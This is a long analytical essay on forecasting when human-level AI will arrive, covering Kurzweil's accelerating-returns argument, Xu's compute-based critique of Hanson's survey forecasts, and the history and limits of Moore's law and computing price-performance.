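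The scientists declared the sequence complete in April 2003, about four and a half years after the 6 per cent mark. Forecasts made in October 1998 would have varied as follows.

| Basis of the forecast | Years to completion |
|---|---|
| Average pace since 1990 | 125 |
| Sequencing capacity in 1998, about 90 million letters a year | 31 |
| The project's own plan | 5 |
| What happened | About 4.5 |

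The forecast in the first row uses the same division as Hanson's survey and was wrong by a factor of nearly thirty. A forecast from current capacity, which ignores the slow early years, was still wrong by a factor of seven. This is strong evidence that projecting an average rate can fail badly, even when the fraction completed is known exactly.

However, the people running the project never expected a constant rate. Their goals for 1993 to 1998 were mainly to map the genome and improve the technology. They planned to sequence only 80 million letters by 1998 across all organisms, less than 3 per cent of the length of one human genome. They sequenced 291 million, including the 180 million human letters. At the project's halfway point, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Passes Midpoint* (1998) described researchers as optimistic about finishing on time and within budget.

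Growth after 1998 was also deliberate. The new plan called for raising capacity to 500 million letters a year by 2003 while halving the cost per letter. According to Russo, Bob Waterston, who directed one of the main sequencing centres, attributed the acceleration to a much larger effort and new, better equipment. Managers had money to spend on a method they knew worked, and they knew how many letters were left to sequence.

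Kurzweil describes the critics differently in his 2001 essay and his 2005 book. In the essay, they say that sequencing the genome would take thousands of years at the speed then possible. In the book, biochemists who had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of the genome expect it to take a century or more, even with reasonable advances. At a constant speed, the whole genome would have taken them 10,000 years, so a forecast of a century assumes an average speed a hundred times higher. If Kurzweil reports them accurately, the biochemists expected considerable acceleration and still underestimated it.

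### Underestimating exponential growth

Psychologists have good evidence that people underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people short series of numbers or graphs and asked them to continue the trend by intuition. One series, for an index of pollution, ran 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years, and participants had to estimate the index five years later. The correct answer is about 22,000. On such tasks, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with growing quantities.

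The participants' answers were too low, but they did not generally follow a straight line. Wagenaar and Sagaria could describe them with an exponential curve whose growth rate was too small, partly offset by a multiplier. The phrase "intuitive linear view" therefore somewhat exaggerates the participants' error.

Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff reported a more literal form of linear thinking in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016). They asked a representative sample of Americans questions about compound growth and paid them for accuracy. About a third ignored compounding. Someone who does this expects 100 dollars growing at 10 per cent a year to become 300 dollars after twenty years, rather than about 673. A simple graphical aid did not reduce the bias. People with a stronger bias had also saved less, so the error seems to matter outside experiments.

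These studies support Kurzweil's first premise, but they can't support the claim that AI progress is exponential. The experimenters chose the growth rate, so they knew the right answer in advance. Their results show how people misjudge quantities that grow exponentially. People would have the same bias if AI advanced by a fixed amount each year, but their low forecasts might then be correct.

Hanson's forecast is linear because he judged past progress in AI to have been roughly steady, so the bias also isn't a good explanation of it. Kurzweil would need evidence about AI to refute the forecast.

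People can also overestimate growth. Kurzweil himself says that investors in the Internet bubble of the late 1990s expected far more than even exponential growth could deliver, and that railway investors did much the same in the 1830s. People who look for exponential curves can easily see them where there aren't any, or assume the wrong doubling time.

He also argues that experts are too cautious because of what he calls "scientist's pessimism". Researchers absorbed in the difficulties of their current work, he says, forget how much better the next generation of tools will be. Hanson trusts veterans because they are so close to the work. Both could be partly right, since a researcher may judge accurately how much work is left and still have little idea how fast future colleagues will do it.

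### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged the argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published by MIT Technology Review in 2011. They accepted that something like the Singularity might happen eventually, but did not expect it by 2045, Kurzweil's date. They argued that it would require both faster computers and software as capable as a human mind, and that writing such software would require a deep scientific understanding of how minds work.

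Allen and Greaves argued that a "complexity brake" keeps scientific understanding from accelerating the way computing does. The deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves added that the law of accelerating returns is only a generalisation from the past and could stop holding. They expected people to be still wondering at the end of the century whether the Singularity was near.

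Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He compared his law to thermodynamics, in which nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable. Individual inventions may be similarly unpredictable while the overall trend is smooth. This answers the objection that discovery is irregular, but not the complexity brake, which is a reason for the overall trend to slow.

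His evidence on software is more relevant. He cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about one minute by 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. So software can improve exponentially, and in this case it improved faster than hardware. But Allen and Greaves were worried about a problem that nobody knew how to define, whereas mathematicians had defined the planning problem precisely from the start and could easily check whether a new algorithm solved it faster.

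Kurzweil also argued that the brain can't be as complicated as others thought, because the genome contains its design. In *Celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), a selection of his essays for the book's fifteenth anniversary, he puts the genome at about 800 million bytes, or 23 million after compression, which is smaller than many ordinary programs. He concludes that many regions of the brain must repeat the same basic pattern. Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain* had already called an earlier version of this argument "awfully bad logic". The genome does limit how much information evolution could have put into the brain's initial design, but a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, particularly when the result depends on how thousands of proteins interact as a body grows.

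The genome is an example of the complexity brake. Sequencing grew exponentially, and its cost fell faster than the cost of computing, according to Discover's *Genomics has bad news for the singularity*. Medicine did not keep pace. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes a *New York Times* report that, ten years after the draft genome, patients had yet to see most of the promised benefits, and geneticists were "almost back to square one" in looking for the roots of common disease. Kurzweil himself has written that completing the sequence was only the start of the "even more daunting" process of understanding it.

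Allen and Greaves assumed that building human-level AI would first require a scientific understanding of the human mind. Language models have since weakened that assumption, because engineers built them by training large neural networks on text, without first working out how the mind produces language. If this approach can reach human level, slow progress in brain science won't hold it back. It also differs from the approach Kurzweil called the most compelling, scanning the brain and copying its design, though his 2001 essay did expect trained neural networks to learn language by reading. Allen and Greaves may still be right that understanding gets harder as it gets deeper, but AI has needed less understanding than either they or Kurzweil expected.

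### Choosing the milestones

Kurzweil's evidence that progress in general is accelerating is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The chart plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie near a straight line. It took two billion years to get from the first life to complex cells, but fourteen years to get from the personal computer to the Web.

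The biologist PZ Myers objected that many of the early milestones were arbitrary choices. Kurzweil had anticipated this objection by combining fifteen lists made by others, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The combined lists gave the same line with more scatter, so it is unlikely that he selected the events to fit it.

But all fifteen lists could have the same bias. People remember and record recent events in more detail than ancient ones, so a list written today will tend to have more entries for the last century than for any century in the Stone Age. The axes add to this bias. The gap between one milestone and the next can't be longer than the time from the first milestone to the present, so recent milestones must have short gaps. If a list contains a few events from each order of magnitude of time, its points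 will lie near a straight line whether or not progress has accelerated.

On Kurzweil's chart, the gap between one milestone and the next is about half the time from the earlier milestone to the present. Life began roughly four billion years before he drew the chart, and the next milestone came about two billion years later. The personal computer appeared roughly thirty years before he drew it, and the next milestone came about fifteen years later. If every gap follows this rule, milestones become infinitely frequent at the present, whenever someone draws the chart. Someone who followed the same rule in 1900 would have put that point in 1900. Progress has sped up since the Stone Age, but this chart is a poor measure of how much.

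Kurzweil cites the physicist Theodore Modis's analysis of the lists as support for exponential growth. But in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the milestones and judged the S-curve better. That curve implied that the rate of change had already peaked and would fall from then on.

Kurzweil's other examples are mostly successes. He cites the number of computers on the Internet, which doubled every year, and chess, in which a computer beat Garry Kasparov five years after Kasparov scorned computer play. In an essay from about 2001, which he chose again for *Celebrating*, Kurzweil also listed human life expectancy among the exponential trends and expected that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. Rich countries have come nowhere near that pace. Skepticblog agreed only that "some technologies"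 progress exponentially, and a list of successes can't establish much more than that.

### From technology to AI

Kurzweil's general argument depends mostly on his second premise, that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. If the rate doesn't double, the intuitive linear view is correct, and there is no exponential growth for replacement technologies to continue. This premise also has the weakest evidence, since it relies on a chart of milestones and a unit of progress that nobody has defined. The evidence for exponential growth in particular technologies, such as DNA sequencing, is far better, but each has its own doubling time.

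Kurzweil's date for the Singularity doesn't depend much on the 20,000 years. As AI Impacts reconstructs it, the date comes largely from extrapolating computer hardware and guessing how much computation it would take to disrupt society on a large scale. Kurzweil calls sufficient hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and devotes much of the essay to software, so Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) overstates his position when it reads the book as claiming that only a lack of computing power stands in the way of real AI. But computing power is the part of his case that he can measure in a definite unit and compare with a target.

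## The argument from growing computing power

Kurzweil uses the growth of computing power to argue that human-level AI will come early. In the 2021 article that includes the investment example, Mark Xu and Carl Shulman argue from the same growth that Robin Hanson's forecast of centuries can't be right. Xu accepts the experts' judgement of past progress and asks what else was happening during the period of that progress.

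Hanson's experts were describing twenty years in which the compute available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. An expert who answered 5 per cent was reporting what research had achieved with the help of that growth. Projecting the same rate forward assumes that the conditions behind it continue, including a thousandfold increase in compute every twenty years. The median answer in Hanson's survey implies a wait of 372 years, or 18.6 such periods, during which compute would grow by a factor of about 10^56.

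### The calculation

Xu's own calculation is more careful. The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the compute that each dollar buys, so he projects the two separately. He assumes that spending on the largest run grows as fast as the world economy, at 3.5 per cent a year, and that the price of compute keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years:

growth in compute = 1.035^372 · 10^(372/7.7)

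The first factor is about 10^5.6 and the second about 10^48.3. Xu rounds them down to 10^5 and 10^48, which gives a product of 10^53. He starts from GPT-3's training run, which used about 10^23 FLOP, so the largest run in the 2390s would use about 10^76 FLOP. Without the rounding, it would be closer to 10^77.

These assumptions are conservative. Xu leaves out the growing share of the world's money that AI developers had been spending on compute. In his calculation, compute grows tenfold only about every seven years, but the compute used to train the largest models had grown tenfold annually for several years.

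The table applies his formula to the waits that AI Impacts derived from the two surveys.

| Respondents | Years from 2020 | Growth in spending | Growth in compute per dollar | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | 372 | 10^5.6 | 10^48.3 | 10^76.9 |
| 2016 survey, 20 years or more in the field | 142 | 10^2.1 | 10^18.4 | 10^43.6 |
| 2016 survey, 10 years or more | 86 | 10^1.3 | 10^11.2 | 10^35.5 |
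| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 | 10^0.5 | 10^4.7 | 10^28.2 |

### Comparison with evolution

Xu rejects the figure of 10^76 because evolution produced human intelligence with far less computation. Ajeya Cotra estimated in a report for Open Philanthropy that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed roughly 10^41 FLOP. If AI needed 10^76, engineers working deliberately would have to be 10^35 times less efficient than evolution, which works by blind trial and error. Cotra's total leaves out the animals' surroundings, which a computer might also have to simulate. Including them could add many orders of magnitude, but it would have to add 35 to reach 10^76.

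Evolution on Earth may also have been lucky. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rarely it happens elsewhere. The computation done on Earth could therefore be much less than evolution typically needs to produce intelligence. But this would justify 10^76 only if intelligence arose on about one Earth-like planet in 10^35, and the observable universe has only something like 10^22 to 10^24 stars.

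Xu doubts that evolution's luck makes the problem look much easier than it is. One of his reasons is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently develop the same trait. A trait that appeared several times on one planet probably wasn't a fluke, and our own existence doesn't explain why it appeared in animals that are not our ancestors.

### Comparison with physical limits

Xu acknowledges that his extrapolation also goes past what physics allows. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Even if each operation erased only one bit, a run of 10^76 FLOP would need about 10^21 times the energy of all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth.

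Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chips could do about 10^6 times as many operations per joule before they approach Landauer's limit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could go further. Energy is only part of the price of compute, but it is hard to imagine a dollar buying 10^48 times as much compute when energy efficiency can improve by perhaps six orders of magnitude.

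Evolution is stronger evidence against Hanson than the physical limits are. He could accept that those limits rule out 372 years of growth in compute, but evolution suggests that human-level AI shouldn't need so much compute.

### The shorter estimates

The 142-year estimate, which comes from only eight people, implies a training run of about 10^43 FLOP. That is about a hundred times Cotra's figure for evolution, and at Landauer's limit it would use as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth in about two days. Xu calls this "more arguable" but still extremely high. It would mean that engineers gained nothing from being able to design what evolution had to find by trial and error, and that AI improved much more slowly with added compute than deep learning did in 2021.

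The price trend behind the 142-year estimate is also doubtful. If the price of compute fell by only Forethought's six orders of magnitude, the decline would end after about 46 years at Xu's pace.

Xu's objection to the estimates of 32 to 36 years is about spending. Many of the 2016 respondents had formed their view of progress while compute for the largest models was growing extremely quickly. Tenfold growth every year for another thirty years would multiply compute by 10^30, which nobody could afford.

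### Progress that seems to come late

Xu and Shulman conclude that the experts' percentages don't rise evenly as compute grows. They expect the last few orders of magnitude to account for most of what people recognise as progress towards human level. An expert could then be right that a thousandfold increase in compute had brought a field 5 per cent of the way to human level, and the remaining 95 per cent could still take far fewer than nineteen more such increases.

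Suppose an expert rates a field at 5 per cent of human level, and this rating doubles each time compute grows by a certain factor. The rating would need about 4.3 doublings to reach 100 per cent. The last column is based on compute growing tenfold every 6.9 years, as in Xu's calculation.

| Growth in compute that doubles the rating | Total growth needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10^4.3 | 30 |
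| 100 times | 10^8.6 | 60 |
| 10,000 times | 10^17.3 | 119 |

The main example is the chimpanzee. People would probably rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities at much less than 90 per cent of human level. Yet chimpanzees appeared after more than 99 per cent of the time evolution has taken, and after more than 90 per cent of the growth in brain size. The second figure holds only if growth is counted in orders of magnitude, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours. The step from a roundworm's 300 or so neurons to a human's 86 billion is about 8.5 orders of magnitude, and the step from chimpanzee to human is about half of one.

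This shows that a small proportional increase in brain size can accompany a very large change in ability, but not that size caused the change. Elephants have bigger brains than people, and much of the human advantage may come from language, which lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned. An AI trained on human writing may get some of that advantage well before it reaches human level in other respects.

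Tom Davidson, a researcher who models how quickly AI might advance, estimated a related gap, between AI that could do 20 per cent of human jobs and AI that could do all of them. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he thought crossing it would take one to nine orders of magnitude more compute, most likely around four, counting better software as extra compute. At Hanson's typical rate of 5 per cent per twenty years, and with Xu's growth in compute, the last 80 per cent would take about 46 orders of magnitude. The share of jobs isn't the same measure as the share of the distance to human level, and the article describes Davidson's considerations as "hand-wavy", but 46 is far above even the top of his range.

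If ability rises faster in the last orders of magnitude of compute, experts should notice progress speeding up. Two-thirds of the respondents in the 2016 survey did. More recently, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, compared with a straight line fitted to data from 2023 onwards. The best fit used two separate lines, and the one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, was two to three times as steep. This acceleration seems to come from a new kind of model, so it is only weak evidence of a faster rise in the last orders of magnitude.

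### Whether compute is the bottleneck

Xu sent Hanson a draft and received no response. One possible reply is that Hanson forecast a date, not an amount of compute. Xu calculated how much compute would be available on that date if present trends continued. That is the amount AI needs only if compute is the limiting factor. If researchers instead lack an idea, most of those 10^76 FLOP could be useless, and the comparison with evolution is no longer persuasive.

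Some ideas can't be replaced with compute. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple rules, would not have matched GPT-3 on any computer, however fast. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reviews a dispute on this point between Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist. Cotra forecasts AI from the compute it might require. Yudkowsky thinks that compute is little help in predicting when AI will arrive without knowledge of the algorithms that will use it.

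Hanson gave an example of his own in 2012, though not for this purpose. He thought work on probability in AI had slowed over the previous thirty years because Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a large advance. Computing power grew by several orders of magnitude over those thirty years, so if Hanson's impression was right, Pearl's book mattered more to the field than that growth did.

But Hanson can't easily dismiss compute altogether. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he writes that AI progress "seems driven in part by computer hardware progress". In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?*, he suggests that hardware may also drive the improvement of algorithms. There may always be plenty of decent ideas that researchers can't explore until computers are fast enough, or people may already know better algorithms that are only worth using on larger machines. He offers this as one hypothesis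 among several. If it is right, algorithms will improve more slowly once hardware does.

The same post quotes research by Katja Grace in which hardware accounts for about half of the progress in chess and Go programs, although the estimates are noisy. Even a precise split would depend on the performance goal. One set of experiments compared Fritz, the program that won the world computer chess championship in 1995, with a modern program. Modern software would have allowed a team to win that year with about a fiftieth of the compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of well over a thousand. Hardware mattered more by that comparison, but software matters more if the goal is to play as well as programs did in 2015, because the old program barely reaches that level even with added compute.

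Recent AI may depend even more on software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. In Xu's calculation, the price of compute falls by only about a quarter a year. Epoch AI warns that the software estimates are very uncertain, and that better training data may account for more of the gain than new algorithms do.

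A defender of Hanson could therefore drop the assumption that compute keeps growing. Suppose compute per dollar rises by Forethought's six orders of magnitude and then stops, while spending still grows with the economy. After 372 years the largest run would use about 10^35 FLOP, less than Cotra's figure for evolution, and the absurdity disappears. But progress would then have to continue at the old rate after growth in compute had nearly stopped. That makes sense if compute contributed little to the progress the experts reported. If it contributed about half, progress should slow, and a constant rate is again the wrong assumption, but this time it would make Hanson's date too early.

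### Years or economic doublings

Hanson sometimes measures the remaining distance in doublings of the world economy. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he takes three centuries as the middle of his range and assumes that the economy doubles every fifteen years, which makes twenty doublings. He then supposes that brain emulations arrive halfway through and make the economy double every month. The last ten doublings would take ten months instead of 150 years.

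Xu takes this as evidence that Hanson's forecast was about the growth of inputs and that he used years for convenience. If so, Hanson seems committed to the claim that AI needs many times the growth in resources that produced the first 5 or 10 per cent. But twenty doublings make the economy only about a million times larger. To get from that to 10^53 times the compute, Xu has to assume that hardware keeps improving as much per economic doubling as it did before, but Hanson expects it to improve more slowly relative to other technologies.

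Counting in doublings also makes the dates less definite than "two to four centuries" suggests. Hanson's estimate puts AI centuries away only if the economy keeps growing at roughly its present rate. Someone who expects much faster growth could accept his estimate of how many doublings remain and still forecast human-level AI this century.

### From refutation to forecast

Xu's argument is strongest against someone who believes that compute drives AI progress, that compute will keep growing as it has, and that human-level AI is still nearly four centuries away. It leaves a very wide range of dates open. In the illustration above, the wait varied from 30 to 119 years depending on how much compute it takes to double the expert's rating, which the surveys didn't measure.

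A forecast based on compute needs more information than the growth in computing power. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes the three parts of Cotra's model: the compute needed to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that requirement, and the growth in the compute that developers can afford. The model can also assign some probability to the case in which no amount of compute would be enough with 2020 algorithms. A forecaster who takes the objection about missing ideas seriously will put more probability on that case.

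Even in short-range forecasts, the assumed growth in compute can move the predicted date by years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used OpenAI's compute spending from 2018 to 2025 and the company's own projections to 2030. When the model allowed for slower growth in compute, it projected that AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. Delays were longer for more demanding milestones. The paper calls the scenario primarily illustrative, and its model assumes that AI progress depends on compute, so the delay doesn't show whether compute is the bottleneck.

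## What Moore's law does and does not show

Kurzweil and Xu both assume that a dollar will keep buying more computing power, and the usual reason for believing this is Moore's law. This exponential trend has lasted for about half a century, but the law is narrower than most people who cite it think.

### What Moore claimed

Gordon Moore was head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor when he published the original forecast in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon carrying many electronic components. Moore explained that adding components to a chip at first makes each one cheaper, because they share the same silicon and packaging. Past a certain point, however, so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. At any given time, therefore, some number of components per chip minimizes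 the cost of each component.

Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and wrote that it had roughly doubled every year. He saw no reason why the rate should not stay nearly constant for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

This was a bold forecast from so little data. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore had drawn a line through five points from 1959 to 1964. But he also had engineering reasons. At the spacing manufacturers could already achieve, 65,000 components would fit into a quarter of a square inch, and he knew of no fundamental obstacle to making chips without faults.

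Ten years later Moore, who had since co-founded Intel, revised the forecast. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) reported that the complexity of the most complex chips had kept close to annual doubling, increasing about 65,000-fold since 1959. He attributed a 640-fold increase to chips that were about 20 times larger and finer lines that fitted about 32 times as many components into the same area. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface on wiring and on insulating the components from one another.

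Moore expected chips to keep getting larger and circuit lines to keep getting finer. But designers had already used most of the wasted space on the chip, and he thought cleverer design could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the 1970s.

Starting from 65,000 components in 1975, annual doubling would have given about two trillion by 2000, while the revised rate of doubling every two years would have given about 380 million. The Pentium 4 processor, which Intel released in November 2000, had 42 million transistors, according to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*. Part of the remaining gap arises because Moore's 1975 figure was for a memory chip, and memory chips pack components more tightly than processors do. Moore improved his forecast by asking what had driven the trend and whether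 each driver could continue, which he could not have learned from a fitted line.

### Other quantities with the same name

People now use "Moore's law" for at least three other trends: improvements in clock speed (the cycles a processor runs each second), energy efficiency (the operations a computer performs per unit of electricity), and price-performance (the computing power one dollar buys). For forty years all of them improved together, so it seldom mattered which one people meant.

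The main reason they improved together was Dennard scaling, which the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues described in 1974. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to C · V² · f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the frequency at which it switches. If engineers make a transistor half as wide and half as long, they can halve both C and V and double f. Its power and area both fall to a quarter, so four times as many transistors can run twice as fast on the same chip without making it hotter. Moore had already noted in 1965 that smaller structures could run faster for the same power per unit area.

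Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because lowering the voltage much further would have made transistors leak too much current. Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip but could no longer run them all faster without overheating it, so they added more processor cores instead.

Exponential growth can stop abruptly, as it did for clock speed. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) gives a median clock speed of 182 million cycles a second for computers of the 1990s and 1.8 billion for those of 2000 to 2006. If that growth had continued, a typical computer in 2026 would run at about a trillion cycles a second, but the fastest desktop processors reach about six billion. A forecaster in 2003 who measured computing by clock speed would have overestimated its growth by a factor of more than a hundred, while one who counted transistors would have done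 well.

Even careful writers mix up the versions of Moore's law. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, writes that Moore's 1975 forecast was a doubling every 18 months, but Moore said two years in his speech. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes that Moore predicted in his 1965 article that the efficiency of microprocessors would double every two years. Moore's article was about components, gave a doubling time of one year, and appeared six years before the first microprocessor.

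In 2002 the Finnish technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi criticised Moore's law, arguing mainly that people had stretched a point about manufacturing costs to cover processor performance, the economics of computing and even the development of society. He also argued that the common versions of the law did not fit the historical data. Kurzweil replied that the growth was still exponential, only with a different doubling time.

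Transistor counts support both Kurzweil and Tuomi. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million 29 years later. That is an increase of about 18,000-fold, or one doubling roughly every two years. Doubling every 18 months, as in the popular version of Moore's law, would have produced a 660,000-fold increase. Kurzweil is right that growth was exponential either way. But the time an exponential forecast gives for reaching a given level is proportional to the doubling time, so Tuomi's complaint matters to anyone trying to predict a date.

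### Computing since 1850

Price-performance is the version of Moore's law that matters most for AI, because it determines how much compute a developer can afford. Nordhaus compiled the longest careful record of it, which covers more than 200 devices between 1850 and 2006, ranging from pencil-and-paper arithmetic to supercomputers.

Nordhaus needed one measure for such different machines. He set the speed of a person calculating by hand at one unit, which is roughly the speed of someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He used addition time for mechanical calculators, a formula that also included factors such as memory for computers from the Second World War to about 1975, and standard tests of performance on demanding tasks for later computers. He then linked these measures into a single series and divided by cost.

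By 2006, computing was about two trillion times faster than in 1850, and a given calculation cost about a seven-trillionth as much after adjusting for inflation. The table shows that this growth was very uneven. Its last column converts Nordhaus's logarithmic rates into the time the cost took to halve.

| Period | Fall in the cost of computing (logarithmic, per cent a year) | Time for the cost to halve |
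|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.6 | About 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61 | 1.1 years |

Before the Second World War, computing improved about as slowly as the rest of the economy. Improvement sped up sharply around 1944, with the first electronic machines. Nordhaus warns that his figures before 1945 may contain large errors, but no plausible error could hide a change this large. Kurzweil's account of one accelerating trend since the electromechanical calculators of 1900 therefore fits the second half of the century much better than the first. In 1940, forty years of data on calculating machines would have given a forecaster no statistical reason to expect the faster improvement that followed.

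The rate also varied a good deal after the war. The differences between the first three post-war decades are too small to mean much, but the jump around 1985 is far outside the margin of error. Computing became about 1,700 times cheaper from 1985 to 1995, whereas at the pace of the previous decade it would have become only about nine times cheaper. Nordhaus could not explain the earlier slowdown.

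His series also depends on the choice of tests. On one set of office tasks, performance per dollar grew by 52 per cent a year between 1992 and 2002, compared with 62 per cent on his own measure. Both rates are fast, but the difference compounds to a factor of 2.7 over ten years.

### Chips and prices up to 2026

Transistor counts have stayed close to Moore's revised forecast. Nvidia's Blackwell AI processor, introduced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors, which amounts to one doubling every two years since Intel's 1971 chip. However, Blackwell joins two pieces of silicon, each about as large as current equipment can print, so part of the increase came from using more silicon.

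Price-performance has improved at a similar pace. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says the cost of a given amount of compute fell by around 30 per cent a year over the previous ten years. At that rate, a dollar buys twice as much compute every 1.9 years. This is a little faster than Xu assumed, but slower than Nordhaus found for the two decades before 2006.

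According to Wiblin, the price of renting an H100, an Nvidia AI chip from 2022, rose by 50 per cent between December 2025 and July 2026, to slightly more than it had been two years earlier. At the usual rate of decline, it would have halved over those two years. A customer renting the chip in July got a third less computing per dollar than in December, even though much better chips were on the market.

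Wiblin thinks the likely reason is that AI models became useful faster than manufacturers could supply chips. The world's stock of AI compute was tripling every year, but the number of machines that print the most advanced chips was growing by only about 20 per cent a year. If he is right, prices rose because buyers were competing for scarce chips, not because the technology got worse, and they may fall again once supply catches up.

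A year or two of rising compute prices would hardly change a forecast that covers centuries, but it matters more to a forecast of human-level AI within a few years, which depends on what developers pay for compute now. Rising prices also show that price-performance depends partly on economic conditions and can worsen even while engineers keep improving the chips.

### Why the trend lasted

One explanation is that no single technology had to sustain the growth. Nordhaus counts seven stages: manual calculation, mechanical devices, electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors. *The real cost of sequencing* describes long exponential trends such as Moore's law as the sum of many S-curves, one for each innovation. Kurzweil's account agrees on this point, as does Moore's own analysis, in which gains from cleverness ran out but gains from finer lines continued.

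The industry also used the forecast as a target. The Computer History Museum calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy because chip engineers had to deliver improvements on its schedule. From the 1990s until 2016, chipmakers and their suppliers published joint roadmaps that set out what each part of the manufacturing process had to achieve, and by when. This helped because a new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals and design software at the same time, and one late supplier delays everyone else. Suppliers that know the schedule can start work years ahead.

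Keeping up with Moore's law became steadily more expensive. *The real cost of sequencing* cites Rock's law, which predicts that the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. If components per chip double every two years, a factory built four years after another and making the same number of chips produces four times as many components for twice the money. The factory cost per component still halves every four years, but only companies that can sell vast numbers of chips can afford to build a factory.

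Research costs grew too. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked how much research each doubling had required. They defined research productivity as the growth rate that a given number of researchers achieves:

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

They assumed a constant growth rate of 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014, which corresponds to a doubling every two years. To count researchers, they collected the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, used patents to estimate how much of it concerned semiconductors, and divided that amount by the average wage of highly skilled workers. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired each year.

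That number rose 18-fold, or about 6.8 per cent a year. Since the growth rate had not changed, research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its 1971 level. It halved about every ten years, or once for every five doublings of the transistor count.

The factor of 18 depends on which spending is counted. The most conservative version gives 8 and the broadest gives 26. Counting only Intel gives 347, but that figure is misleading because Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971. Missing data on other early firms would cause a similar but smaller error, a risk Bloom and colleagues acknowledge. They also mention that twice as many researchers may not produce twice as many ideas, since some will duplicate each other's work. This duplication could explain part of the measured decline in productivity. But even if they halved the growth rate of research effort to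 allow for it, productivity would still have fallen considerably.

A simple model shows how much the extra researchers mattered. Suppose research productivity depends only on how far the technology has advanced, and falls at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured. If A is the transistor count relative to 1971 and effort stays at its 1971 level, the growth rate is:

growth rate = 0.35 · A^(−0.19)

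Growth slows as A rises, and the solution is:

A = (1 + 0.068t)^5.1

Under these assumptions, constant effort would have raised transistor counts about a thousandfold over 43 years instead of about three million-fold, and by the end they would be doubling only every eight years or so. That growth would not be exponential. The industry achieved exponential growth by increasing its effort exponentially, which it could do because better chips kept attracting more customers.

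### How well such trends predict

Moore's law is one famous case. Two studies tested similar trends across many technologies by hindcasting, which means picking a past date, forecasting from the data available before it, and comparing the forecast with what happened next.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used the costs of 62 technologies to compare six proposed laws. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. Another was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production. Under Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles:

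cost = a · x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production, and a and b are constants that differ between technologies.

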